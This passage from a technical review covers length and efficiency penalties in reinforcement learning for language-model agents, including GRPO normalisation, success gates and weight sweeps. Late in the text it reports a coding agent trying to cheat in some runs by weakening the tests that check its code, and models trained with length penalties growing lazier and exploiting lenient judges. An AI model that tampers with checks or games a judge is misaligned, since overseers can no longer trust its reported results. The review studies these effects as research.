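where $b$ is the largest possible bonus, $m$ is the number of successes, and the sum covers the other successes. Three successes of 10, 12 and 20 steps would earn 93%, 57% and less than 1% of the maximum bonus. The bonuses in a group always average half the maximum, so halving the length of every run would earn nothing extra.

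A 3-billion-parameter agent trained with this bonus succeeded on 98.4% of 128 household tasks in a text-based simulation, compared with 97.7% for a bonus based on absolute length and 93.0% for no length reward. The two bonuses differ by only one task. Doubling the exponent, which makes the comparison sharper, reduced success to 93.8%. Either the method is sensitive to the exponent, or results vary by several points between training runs and all these differences could be chance.

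A simpler option is a free allowance. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent with this reward for a completed success:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \le N \\ 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N) & \text{if } n > N \end{cases}$$

The agent can write $N$ tokens without a penalty, and every doubling after that lowers the reward for a success by the same amount. With invented values of $N = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a success earns 0.93 at 20,000 tokens and 0.86 at 40,000. The logarithm keeps the reward for very long successes well above the reward for failures. LACONIC does this by capping its multiplier.

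Kim and colleagues introduced the penalty in the third of five training rounds. On 500 real software issues, the average output fell from 16,300 tokens after the second round to 13,200 after the third, while the share of issues solved rose from 53.4% to 58.3%. Average output then rose to 19,300 tokens after the fifth round, which used harder tasks and a longer context limit.

The number of steps kept rising, from 30 after the second round to 63 after the fifth. The penalty covered only the tokens the agent wrote, so it did not discourage brief extra steps. An assistant that behaved the same way would send more but shorter messages, which may not be an improvement for a user who has to answer each one.

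### Collapse with and without a gate

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, argue that even a tiny penalty on the length of wrong answers eventually ruins the model. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers, and varied the weight on the length of wrong ones. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of the test problems, using 5,553 tokens on average.

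| Weight on wrong answers | Final accuracy | Final average tokens | Start of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 | None |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 | Step 600 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 | Step 600 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 | Step 800 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 | Step 1,000 |

Their explanation has two parts. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the penalty pushes the wrong ones to get slightly shorter at every update. When all sixteen answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only by length penalty, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn a trivial difference into a large update. On problems the model solves 20% of the time, about 3% of groups are entirely wrong.

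The experiments don't fit this explanation well. The published formula for these runs subtracts the most from a wrong answer when it is short, so it encourages long wrong answers. If the code matches the formula, this term worked against the collapse. That would explain why the collapse came later as the weight increased, whereas Lee and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite. In that case, the bonus for short correct answers, which all five runs shared, would be the more likely cause.

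Another of their runs is better evidence against penalising the length of failed answers. It subtracted up to 0.3 for length from every answer's reward, right or wrong, and the model ended with 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens. But a reward from *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) also led to collapse, with 55.8% accuracy. Lee and colleagues count it among the methods that penalise the length of wrong answers, but it is a gated method, since its formula gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length.

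A gate doesn't prevent collapse, because among correct answers the shorter one always scores higher, however short both already are. A model can learn to write very little on easy problems and then do the same on problems where it needs to write more. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) reports a milder version of this. Its penalty applied only to correct answers and averaged zero across them, so a group could earn more overall only by getting more answers right. The model still lost some accuracy in exchange for shorter answers.

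Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward), keeps the gate and adjusts the bonus during training. The bonus depends on an answer's length relative to a budget set at 85% of the recent average length of correct answers. The bonus's weight starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time, but shrinks by 5% at a time when accuracy has fallen by more than two points over the last 100 steps.

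The moving budget probably does not help prevent over-compression, because as the budget shrinks, a saving of 100 tokens becomes a larger fraction of it and earns a larger bonus. The adjustable weight seems more likely to help, since it reduces the pressure to shorten responses once accuracy falls.

ACOER reached 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than the original model. Training on accuracy alone reached 88.8% with 4,091 tokens, so the length bonus roughly halved the output and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The ACOER result comes from a single run. That run was stable, but this is weak evidence that ACOER prevents collapse, because the version with a fixed bonus was stable in one run and collapsed in the other.

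### Switching the penalty off when accuracy falls

Other methods also make the penalty depend on the model's accuracy. Short-RL, which Zhu and Li (2025) include in their survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, penalises only correct answers and switches the penalty off when accuracy across the training batch drops. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) describes a method that gradually lowers or raises the penalty's weight instead. The method cut the length of answers to maths problems by more than half with comparable accuracy.

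Average accuracy can hide a loss on hard problems. ACOER's overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points, within its two-point tolerance, but accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Small gains on problems of medium difficulty offset most of this loss. An assistant's average could similarly hide worse service for everyone with an unusual request.

Checking accuracy on each question avoids this. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) applies no length penalty until enough of the answers sampled for a question are correct, then increases the penalty as the share of correct answers rises. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter scientific model whose training penalised length only on questions it usually got right. Its answers were substantially shorter than without the penalty, and its rewards during training were about the same. On the hard task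 at the start of this section, with one success in ten, such a rule would not penalise length even in the successful conversations.

FrogNano's training does almost the reverse. Kim and colleagues discard any group in which all eight attempts succeed, because success alone then gives the agent nothing to learn from. The length penalty therefore applies only to tasks the agent sometimes fails, not to those it has mastered, where brevity is safest. This may explain some of the later growth in output, but the agent solved most of the training tasks about half the time, so few groups succeeded completely.

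### The cost of failed conversations

The main objection to a gate is that people also spend effort on conversations that fail. A customer might answer fifteen questions about a lost parcel before learning that the assistant can't open a claim. A gated reward gives this conversation zero, the same as if the assistant had said so in its first reply.

The gate even encourages the assistant to keep going when success is unlikely. Suppose ten more questions would give it a 1% chance of success. Stopping earns nothing, so asking them is worthwhile as long as a success at that length still earns a positive reward. Under the old dialogue convention, which deducts 0.05 per turn whether or not the task succeeds, ten more turns would need a 50% chance of success to be worthwhile.

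If 0.05 per 1,000 tokens accurately measures how much effort burdens the user, subtracting the penalty regardless of success was right on the hard task. The assistant should decline, because the average user would lose more than they gained from either attempt. The gate is easier to defend as a way to keep the assistant trying while it learns than as a description of what users want.

Failures may get shorter even without a penalty, because habits learned from successes carry over. On BrowseComp, many of the original models' failures ran into the limit of 100 rounds, and Xie and colleagues report that SlimSearcher made such long runs much less common. When Kim and colleagues tested FrogNano with an unfamiliar set of tools, it reached the turn limit in 9.8% of runs, compared with 31.6% for the model they started from.

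These results are encouraging, but neither isolates the effect of the gated penalty. SlimSearcher's model was also trained before reinforcement learning on examples chosen for being short, and FrogNano also got better at the tasks. Failed runs may also contain more waste to begin with. In annotated runs from a simulated online shop, Liu and colleagues found errors in 29.8% of the steps in SCOPE's successful group and 57.6% in its failed group.

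One remedy is to add a small penalty that applies whether or not the task succeeds, alongside the gated one. On the hard task, an extra 0.01 per 1,000 tokens leaves the thorough policy with a score of 0.055 and the quick one with 0.0145, so the thorough policy still scores higher. The assistant would now stop when another 1,000 tokens added less than about one percentage point to its chance of success.

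The danger, as Lee and colleagues describe it, is that the model learns only to be brief from a group of failures. *ERR+* (2026) presents a compromise for reasoning models, in which a wrong answer longer than the group's average incurs a bounded penalty but a shorter one gets no bonus. In a group of failures, this leaves no incentive to go below the average. The average can still fall from one update to the next, so the compromise probably slows the slide towards empty answers without ruling it out.

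A cap on turns limits the worst case but needs a rule for conversations that reach it, and methods differ on how harsh that rule is. FrogNano gives a reward of 0.5 if the solution is correct when the agent runs out of time, turns or tokens. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), an answer that exceeds the maximum length earns −1, which is worse than an ordinary wrong answer. In a conversation, that rule would give the assistant a reason to guess as it approached the cap. A cap also doesn't encourage an assistant to stop on turn 3 instead of turn 14.

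The third possibility is to give credit for stopping early and saying so. If an honest stop earns 0.05 on the hard task, an assistant capable of the thorough policy should still try, since trying would earn 0.085, but one capable only of the quick policy should stop, since trying would earn only 0.0195. The credit could also shrink with each question, so that stopping at once earns more than stopping after many questions.

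Penalising failure has a similar effect. GRPO-LEAD's reward is about 1 for a correct answer of average length and −1 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is positive only when the chance of success is above 50%. An assistant that could stop for a reward of zero would attempt only tasks it was more likely than not to complete.

Credit for stopping is easy to abuse, however. An assistant that starts training with a 2% success rate would earn the most reward by stopping every time, so it would never discover the thorough policy. With simulated users, a developer can reduce this risk by including some tasks known to be impossible and giving the credit only on those. The assistant would then have to learn which requests are hopeless. This seems the most promising of the replies for customer service, where an early handover to a person is often the best outcome available.

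### Partial success and mistaken verdicts

A gate also needs a definition of success, which is harder to set when a task can be partly completed. In the simulated shop, an agent buys a product and is scored on how well it meets the customer's requirements. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SCOPE met every requirement in 85.2% of tasks and averaged a score of 87.9. A rival method, AgentOPSD, averaged a higher score, 90.4, but met every requirement in only 69.5% of tasks. A gate that opens only for complete success would not penalise length in nearly a third of AgentOPSD's purchases, many of which must have been almost right.

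Such a gate can also score a partial success above a complete one. If a purchase that meets 90% of the requirements earns 0.9 with no length penalty, and a perfect one earns 1 minus a penalty of 0.15, the perfect purchase scores only 0.85. SCOPE avoids this by adding a bonus to complete successes, which can never push them below partial ones.

Multiplying a graded success score by an efficiency factor removes the threshold. It also helps with CollabLLM's document task, where subtraction ranked the worse of two invented drafts higher. With a gate and the same weight, the better draft scores 0.30 and the worse one 0.28. The penalty is now a percentage of the success score, and it matters less when that score covers a narrow range.

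A language model that judges success will sometimes be wrong, and the effect depends on whether it rejects real successes or accepts failures. If it rejects one real success in five, regardless of length, every policy's gated score falls by a fifth and their order stays the same. If the penalty is instead subtracted whether or not the task succeeds, these mistakes shrink the success term but not the penalty. This has the same effect as raising the penalty's weight, so it favours quicker policies.

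The gate offers no such protection when the judge accepts failures. Suppose a careful assistant succeeds 90% of the time in 1,500 tokens and a hasty one 70% of the time in 500. With a penalty of 0.15 per 1,000 tokens, the careful assistant earns an average reward of 0.70 and the hasty one 0.65. If the judge accepts a third of all failures, the hasty assistant earns more, 0.74 to 0.72. Subtracting the penalty on every attempt, without the gate, produces the same reversal.

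Length penalties may also make assistants more likely to exploit a lenient judge. The LessWrong post *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports that models trained with such penalties on maths became lazier and took more shortcuts, although it concludes that none of the side effects was too concerning. Kim and colleagues confirmed attempts to cheat in about 2–3% of FrogNano's runs, most often by weakening the tests that decide whether the code works. None of these attempts succeeded, because the testing system restored the original tests.

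A judge reading a conversation has no original tests to restore. To catch an assistant that luckily guessed which of two addresses the customer meant, the judge would have to check whether the customer had confirmed the address, as well as whether the parcel went to the right place.

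## How reward normalisation changes the weight that was set

A developer can set a weight of 0.0001 per token and get an assistant that behaves as if the weight were ten times higher, because the last step in calculating GRPO's group-normalised advantage is to divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### How the weight cancels out

Suppose every conversation in a group succeeds, so that conversation $i$ earns $1 - wC_i$. If $\bar{C}$ is the group's average length and $\sigma_C$ the standard deviation of its lengths, the rewards have a standard deviation of $w\,\sigma_C$, and the advantage is

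$$A_i = \frac{(1 - wC_i) - (1 - w\bar{C})}{w\,\sigma_C} = -\frac{C_i - \bar{C}}{\sigma_C}$$

When every response in a group succeeds, normalising the rewards cancels the weight on length. For example, four successes of 800, 900, 1,000 and 1,100 tokens earn rewards of 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89 at a weight of 0.0001 per token, and −7, −8, −9 and −10 at a weight of 0.01. After normalisation, the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 in both cases.

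Successes of 800, 801, 802 and 803 tokens would have the same four advantages, although no user would notice the difference in length. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that this kind of division makes updates noisier on tasks whose rewards barely vary.

Arora and Zanette (2025) noticed the problem early, in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. Their penalty places the rewards of correct answers between $1 - \alpha$ and 1, where $\alpha$ is the weight. If the rewards are spread evenly over that range, the shortest correct answer has a normalised advantage of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

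If the conversations of 900 and 1,100 tokens fail, and the penalty applies to failures too, a weight of 0.0001 gives the two successes advantages of +1.02 and +0.98, and the failures −0.98 and −1.02. These advantages come almost entirely from success or failure. A weight of 0.001 gives the successes advantages of +1.16 and +0.80, so the gap between them grows from 0.04 to 0.36. Normalisation doesn't change the trade-off that the weight sets between success and length, because dividing by the standard deviation scales both by the same factor. At 0.001, 100 extra tokens still offset a gain of ten percentage points in success.

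If all four conversations fail, an ungated penalty gives the shortest one an advantage of +1.34, the same as the best of four successes would get. Lee and colleagues partly blamed this effect for the collapse of their models. With a success-gated penalty, all four rewards are zero and the group has no influence on training.

### How the effective weight changes during training

GRPO preserves the relative weight of success and tokens within each group, but it changes how much each group counts because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every response in a group succeeds, the rewards differ only by length, and the division gives those differences the same spread as the rewards in any other group. In groups of eight, all the responses succeed 0.4% of the time on a task with a 50% success rate and 43% of the time on a task with a 90% success rate.

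Adding up the expected updates from all the groups gives an estimate of how normalisation changes the weight. In the table, the weight is set to 0.1 per 1,000 tokens on every conversation, all tasks are equally hard, and lengths vary independently of success with a standard deviation of 112 tokens, as in the example.

| Success rate | Groups of eight that all succeed | Effective weight per 1,000 tokens |
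|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.14 |
| 80% | 17% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 43% | 1.6 |

The effective weight therefore rises as the assistant improves, even though the weight that was set stays the same. For the four invented policies, a set weight of 0.1 should select C, which succeeds 80% of the time. But at that success rate the effective weight is 0.73, and A is the best policy at any effective weight above 0.30. Switching to A, which succeeds half the time, would lower the effective weight to 0.14 and make C the best policy again. Training might alternate between A and C or settle somewhere in between, but it would not simply find C, as the developer's weight implies it should.

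An adjustable multiplier has the same problem if it is part of the reward before normalisation, as in LACONIC. When every response in a group succeeds but some exceed the limit, a multiplier of 0.01 has as strong an effect after normalisation as a multiplier of 1, and the effect disappears only when the multiplier is practically zero.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, report results that fit this account. They trained a maths model with Arora and Zanette's reward at weights of 0.01 and 0.2. On the MATH500 benchmark, answers averaged 1,349 tokens at the lower weight and 1,265 at the higher one, compared with 5,788 for GRPO without a penalty. Increasing the weight twentyfold shortened answers by only 6%, but cut accuracy from 76.0% to 60.5%.

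Li and colleagues blame a different division, the one in the reward that converts each answer's length to standard deviations from the group's mean. On an easy question, where the answers are nearly the same length, a few extra tokens then lower the reward as much as several hundred do on a hard one. Their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two divisions, and both probably contributed.

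Over a whole training run, the weight usually keeps some influence, because many groups contain both successes and failures. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the same cancellation for a penalty on text that a model writes after it first reaches its answer. When they trained with GRPO at coefficients of 0.0002 and 0.0005, the lower coefficient still gave a 4.0% greater improvement in accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which agents received an extra reward for predictions. Changing the coefficient on that reward over a tenfold range had no consistent effect on the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting.

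### Dropping groups with equal task rewards

One remedy is to train only on groups that contain both successes and failures. The next table uses the four lengths from the example to show how much a conversation's advantage rises for every 100 tokens it saves. It also shows the effect of leaving out the division.

| Method | All succeed, weight 0.0001 | All succeed, weight 0.001 | Half succeed, weight 0.0001 | Half succeed, weight 0.001 |
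|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Dropping groups with equal task rewards | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Omitting the standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The filter has to check the task reward before any length penalty is subtracted, as FrogNano's does. A group of four successes with different lengths has four different total rewards, so a filter on the total would keep the groups that cause the problem.

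In the groups of eight that remain, the standard deviation of success lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the effective weight of a small penalty varies by a factor of at most about 1.5 and is again close to a fixed exchange rate. However, the effective weight is zero on tasks that the assistant always completes.

An adjustable multiplier would then respond to the average cost over all conversations, but the penalty would apply only on tasks with mixed results. If long conversations on easy tasks pushed the average over the limit, the multiplier would rise and shorten conversations on harder tasks instead.

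Chang and colleagues use this filter as part of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. DAPO needed 50 training steps to shorten answers as much as GRPO did in 600. But they attribute the speed to another feature of DAPO, a gradual penalty for answers near the maximum length, so the comparison is little evidence that the filter helps.

Li and colleagues also drop groups in which every answer gets the top score. Their method multiplies the task reward by a factor that falls as an answer gets longer relative to its group. On the 2024 AIME competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 60.1% of problems with 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for GRPO. This suggests that a model can learn to give shorter answers without a length signal from groups in which every answer is correct, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping those groups either.

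### Omitting the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler change in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the group of four successes, the shortest conversation then has an advantage of 0.015 at a weight of 0.0001 and 1.5 at a weight of 0.01. The weight means the same thing on every task, and a multiplier again works as it does in the Lagrangian.

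The longest success still has a negative advantage, because subtracting the mean always leaves some conversations below zero. At a low weight, though, training now discourages that success only slightly.

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length. Ordinary GRPO spreads an advantage of −1 over all of a response's tokens, so each token in a 500-token failure is discouraged four times as much as each token in a 2,000-token failure. This encourages long failures and works against an efficiency penalty. In tests on maths problems, Dr. GRPO substantially shortened wrong answers and kept responses from growing after the reward had levelled off. Those tests rewarded only correctness, so they are not direct evidence about the weight of a length penalty.

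Arora and Zanette found that adding the division to their own method sharply reduced both answer length and accuracy. Without it, raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.4 gradually shortened answers and lowered accuracy. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds that normalisation also changes the result of training with a bonus for diverse answers, moving the point where training settles by up to 0.19 on a scale of 0 to 1. Trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the predicted values.

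The choice of normalisation seems to matter less when the reward is for correctness alone. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that Dr. GRPO beat ordinary GRPO by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two short runs of a 1-billion-parameter model. The runs differed from each other by about as much.

Omitting the division by the standard deviation can also remove a useful signal. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right output format. Over five runs, the model trained with ordinary GRPO produced the right format 76.3% of the time, while the model trained without the division never did. This is probably because ordinary GRPO amplifies differences in format when every call in a group is equally wrong. The same amplification makes a small length penalty too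 strong.

### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, the method in that paper, standardises each reward within the group before applying the weights. For success and length,

$$A_i = w_S\,\frac{S_i - \bar{S}}{\sigma_S} - w_C\,\frac{C_i - \bar{C}}{\sigma_C}$$

where $\bar{S}$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the success rewards. If everything in the group succeeds, the success term is zero and the length term is still multiplied by $w_C$, so the weight no longer cancels.

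In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed normalising each reward separately, with equal weights. They prove that GRPO's advantage correlates most strongly with the reward that varies most. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. After separate normalisation, both correlations are about 0.71.

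One experiment combined a quality score that tends to favour long answers with a reward for staying close to a reference length. For a small Qwen model, GRPO raised the quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. Dr. GRPO raised the quality score further, to 6.24, and lowered the length reward to 0.34. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44.

Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when two important rewards conflict, but a developer who would accept slightly worse lengths for better answers would prefer one of the other models. Giving the two rewards equal influence is also a choice of weight, and here it left the model with almost nothing to learn.

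Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on maths problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. In the gated version, only correct answers could earn the length point. The table shows accuracy on AIME, then the share of answers over the limit.

| Model and length reward | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, ungated | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
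| DeepSeek-R1-7B, ungated | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, gated | 55.4%, 85.6% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, ungated | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures in every row. With the ungated reward, Liu and colleagues compared the methods on five benchmarks for each of the three models. GDPO had fewer answers over the limit in all fifteen comparisons, but it was more accurate in only ten and less accurate in four. Their claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO is therefore fair for length but too strong for accuracy.

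Separate normalisation didn't make the ungated weight much easier to use. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit. With the gated reward, the share rose steadily under both methods as the weight fell. Liu and colleagues explain that the length reward is much easier to satisfy than the correctness reward, so the model satisfies it first at almost any weight unless the gate prevents this.

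The weight also no longer sets a fixed penalty per token. Suppose half the conversations in a group succeed, the success weight is 1 and the length weight is 0.1. If the lengths have a standard deviation of 112 tokens, 100 extra tokens lower the advantage as much as a 4.5-percentage-point drop in success. If the standard deviation is 1,120 tokens, they lower it only as much as a 0.45-point drop. *BalCapRL* (2026) notes more generally that two responses with the same weighted total can have different advantages under this method. An adjustable multiplier could still push the average length towards a limit, but its final value would no longer show how much another 1,000 tokens would increase success.

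GDPO also rescales all the advantages in a batch at the end. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) works out the effect for a single reward. If rewards vary within only a quarter of the groups, this step doubles those groups' advantages. The rescaling changes the size of the update but not the balance between success and length.

Developers can keep the effective weight from shifting by estimating each reward's scale once and keeping it fixed. Ichihara and colleagues found that this worked almost as well as MO-GRPO in machine translation, which suggests that choosing a sensible scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. But they warn that reward statistics differ between datasets, and that a scale estimated from the wrong data can make training unstable.

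A weight copied from another project can't be interpreted without knowing the normalisation used with it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that a single setting in the TRL training library switches to normalising each reward separately. The same weights then apply to standardised rewards instead of raw ones, so a length weight of 0.0001 that was reasonable when applied to a raw token count would have almost no effect.

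## How much learned behaviour depends on the weight

A developer who knows how the training code normalises rewards still has to find out what a given weight does to the assistant. The *sensitivity* of training to the weight is the change in success and in cost when the weight changes by a given factor. If $S(w)$ and $C(w)$ are the success rate and average cost of an assistant trained at weight $w$, multiplying the weight by $k$ changes them by

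$$S(kw) - S(w) \quad \text{and} \quad C(kw) - C(w)$$

In the LACONIC experiments, raising a fixed multiplier from 0.01 to 0.05 nearly halved answer length and lowered accuracy by 4.1 points.

Two weights are too few to test how much behaviour depends on the weight. In the four-policy example, weights of 0.05 and 0.29 per 1,000 tokens give the same assistant, while 0.29 and 0.31 give very different ones. The developer needs to try several weights to see where behaviour changes, with several training runs at each to separate the weight's effect from random variation between runs. The results should list success and cost separately for every run, because a combined score doesn't show which of them changed. The developer should also test with a user simulator that wasn't used in training, in case the assistant has learned habits that work only on the original one.

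### Sweeps of length penalties in maths and code

Arora and Zanette trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 maths problems. They used the reward described earlier, which penalises length only when the answer is correct, and tried penalty weights of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

The effect was gradual up to a weight of 0.2. At 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on the MATH benchmark fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by about a point. At 0.2, its answers to AIME competition problems fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by about two points. The penalty did not cause all of this shortening, since training at a weight of zero also shortened answers on both tests. Compared with training at zero, a weight of 0.2 reduced token use by 22% on AIME and by 77% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems. How much a given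 weight shortens answers therefore depends heavily on how much room the task leaves for unnecessary tokens.

Accuracy dropped most at a weight of 0.4. This is surprising in theory, because Arora and Zanette prove that for any weight below 1, the best policy under their reward answers every question correctly. Every correct answer receives some reward, while wrong answers receive none, so a model that can answer every question correctly gains nothing by getting one wrong. The lost accuracy must therefore come from the model's limits or from how it learned. Arora and Zanette suspect the learning, since answers shortened very quickly at 0.4 and the model probably had no time to adapt.

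The proof doesn't apply to an assistant that has to ask questions. Two users can open with the same request and want different things, so no single reply is right for both. Asking uses tokens and raises the chance of success without guaranteeing it, so the best policy depends on the weight.

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota ran a wider sweep, varying the strength of three length-control methods, including Arora and Zanette's, and testing the resulting models on maths and code. As the penalty shortened answers, accuracy often rose to a peak at a middling length and then fell. With the best setting of Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% of the 2024 AIME problems using about 6,600 tokens. Without a length penalty, it solved 19.5% using more than 12,000.

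On the 2025 AIME, though, accuracy in the same family of models rose with answer length, from 13.3% to 21.5%. A developer would conclude that a fairly strong penalty helps if they tested only on the 2024 problems, but that any penalty hurts if they tested only on the 2025 ones. Each competition has just 30 problems, so chance may explain part of the difference. The 2025 problems were also the hardest in the study, and Nohara and colleagues think it plausible that none of their models wrote answers long enough to reach peak accuracy.

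To explain the peak, they sampled many answers to each problem. As answers got longer, the most common answer was right more often, but a growing share of the samples disagreed with it. Longer answers would therefore suit someone who could take a vote among 64 samples, but not a user who gets a single reply.

Their experiments also show why one training run per weight isn't enough. ALP subtracts a penalty that is proportional to length and stronger on problems the model usually gets right. At a coefficient of 0.0001, the first run failed after a sudden mismatch between the probabilities that the text-generating software and the training software computed for the same tokens. A second run with identical settings finished normally, so the first run alone would have given the false impression that this coefficient makes training fail.

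Training settings unrelated to length can also shorten answers. In preliminary tests, making many small updates from each large batch of samples caused answers to shrink and scores to fall, while using each batch for a single update kept scores stable. *DLER* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, studies a simple length penalty that cuts answers off at a maximum length, and attributes the resulting loss of accuracy to poor optimisation. Nvidia's researchers normalised rewards across the whole batch and made two other changes to training. They cut output by more than 70% and exceeded the accuracy of all the earlier methods they compared. If they are right, some of the sensitivity that developers attribute to a weight comes from the rest of the training setup.

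### Penalising requests for the user's feedback

The maths and code experiments have no user, but Yao, Cen and colleagues penalised user involvement in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, which introduces a method called BAO. They started from the familiar objective of task reward minus a weight times a cost, here the number of actions that involve the user. They trained with three weights, $w_1 < w_2 < w_3$, and concluded that tuning the weight alone "fails to improve the trade-off" between performance and user involvement.

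The conclusion is less damaging to fixed weights than it sounds. A weight selects among the policies that training can find, and shouldn't be expected to make better ones available. A higher weight that reduces involvement but also lowers success somewhat is working as intended. The test would count against fixed weights if a higher weight made both measures worse, or if a small change in the weight had a drastic effect. But Yao and colleagues identify the three weights only by their order, so a reader can't tell whether they differ by a tenth or a hundredfold, and can't calculate from the results how sensitive behaviour is to the weight.

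They attribute the failure to a shortage of good behaviour to reinforce, because an untrained model rarely keeps track of what it has ruled out or plans how to use its remaining turns. BAO therefore first trains the model to imitate sample conversations written by GPT-4o, in which the agent revises its guesses after bad news and chooses questions that can eliminate many possibilities at once.

Reinforcement learning follows, without the overall penalty on user involvement. Two narrower penalties replace it. The first subtracts a fixed amount, $\lambda_{\text{ans}}$, whenever the agent involves the user on two turns in a row. The second applies to a failed conversation that ends after $T'$ turns when the limit was $T$, and subtracts

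$$\lambda_{\text{think}}\,\frac{T - T'}{T'}$$

from the reward of every turn. Over the whole conversation this adds up to $\lambda_{\text{think}}(T - T')$, so a failure after 5 of 15 turns loses $10\lambda_{\text{think}}$ and a failure after 14 turns loses only $\lambda_{\text{think}}$. This is the opposite of an ordinary efficiency penalty. It exists because some agents spent their whole token allowance on thinking and ran out before they had asked enough.

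Yao and colleagues tested BAO on three games from UserRL, the suite described in the first section. In Function-Gym, the agent has to work out a hidden formula with four inputs. It can try inputs, see the results, and submit a prediction for one test case. In Telepathy-Gym, it asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden thing or person. In Turtle-Gym, it also asks yes-or-no questions, but to uncover the twist behind a strange story. The table gives each 4-billion-parameter agent's score, followed by the share of its actions that involved the user.

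| Training | Function-Gym | Telepathy-Gym | Turtle-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL | 0.53, 38% | 0.66, 43% | 0.06, 76% |
| BAO | 0.69, 21% | 0.66, 19% | 0.11, 29% |
| BAO without its special demonstrations | 0.47, 25% | 0.56, 15% | 0.11, 34% |
| BAO without its penalties | 0.72, 38% | 0.56, 53% | 0.08, 87% |

In Function-Gym, the higher score comes from the demonstrations and the lower user involvement comes from the penalties. Adding the penalties to an agent trained on the demonstrations cut user involvement from 38% to 21% and lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.69. The scores are consistent with a test set of 78 problems, which would make that drop two problems. BAO's lead over UserRL would be 13 problems, which is harder to attribute to chance.

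The main comparison has no agent that combines the demonstrations with a plain penalty on every user-involved action, so a well-chosen fixed weight might have done just as well once the model had good behaviour to build on. The narrow penalty is still probably easier to set, because an agent can avoid it entirely by gathering some information between two submissions. Once the coefficient is large enough to teach that habit, raising it further should change little, whereas a penalty on every submission keeps discouraging useful ones as the weight rises.

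"User involvement" also has an unusual meaning here, covering only the submission of an answer for feedback. The yes-or-no questions in Telepathy-Gym and Turtle-Gym count as actions on the environment, even though a language model answers them much as a person would. An agent that asks nine questions and then submits one answer has an involvement rate of 10%, while an agent that submits the right answer immediately has a rate of 100%. For a customer-service assistant, BAO's results give some indication of how often the customer has to reject a wrong booking, but little indication of how many questions the customer has to answer.

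### Jumps between policies and early penalties

Some sensitivity to the weight comes from the objective itself, like the jump from C to A in the four-policy example. Other sensitivity depends on the path training takes, and a developer can do more about this second kind.

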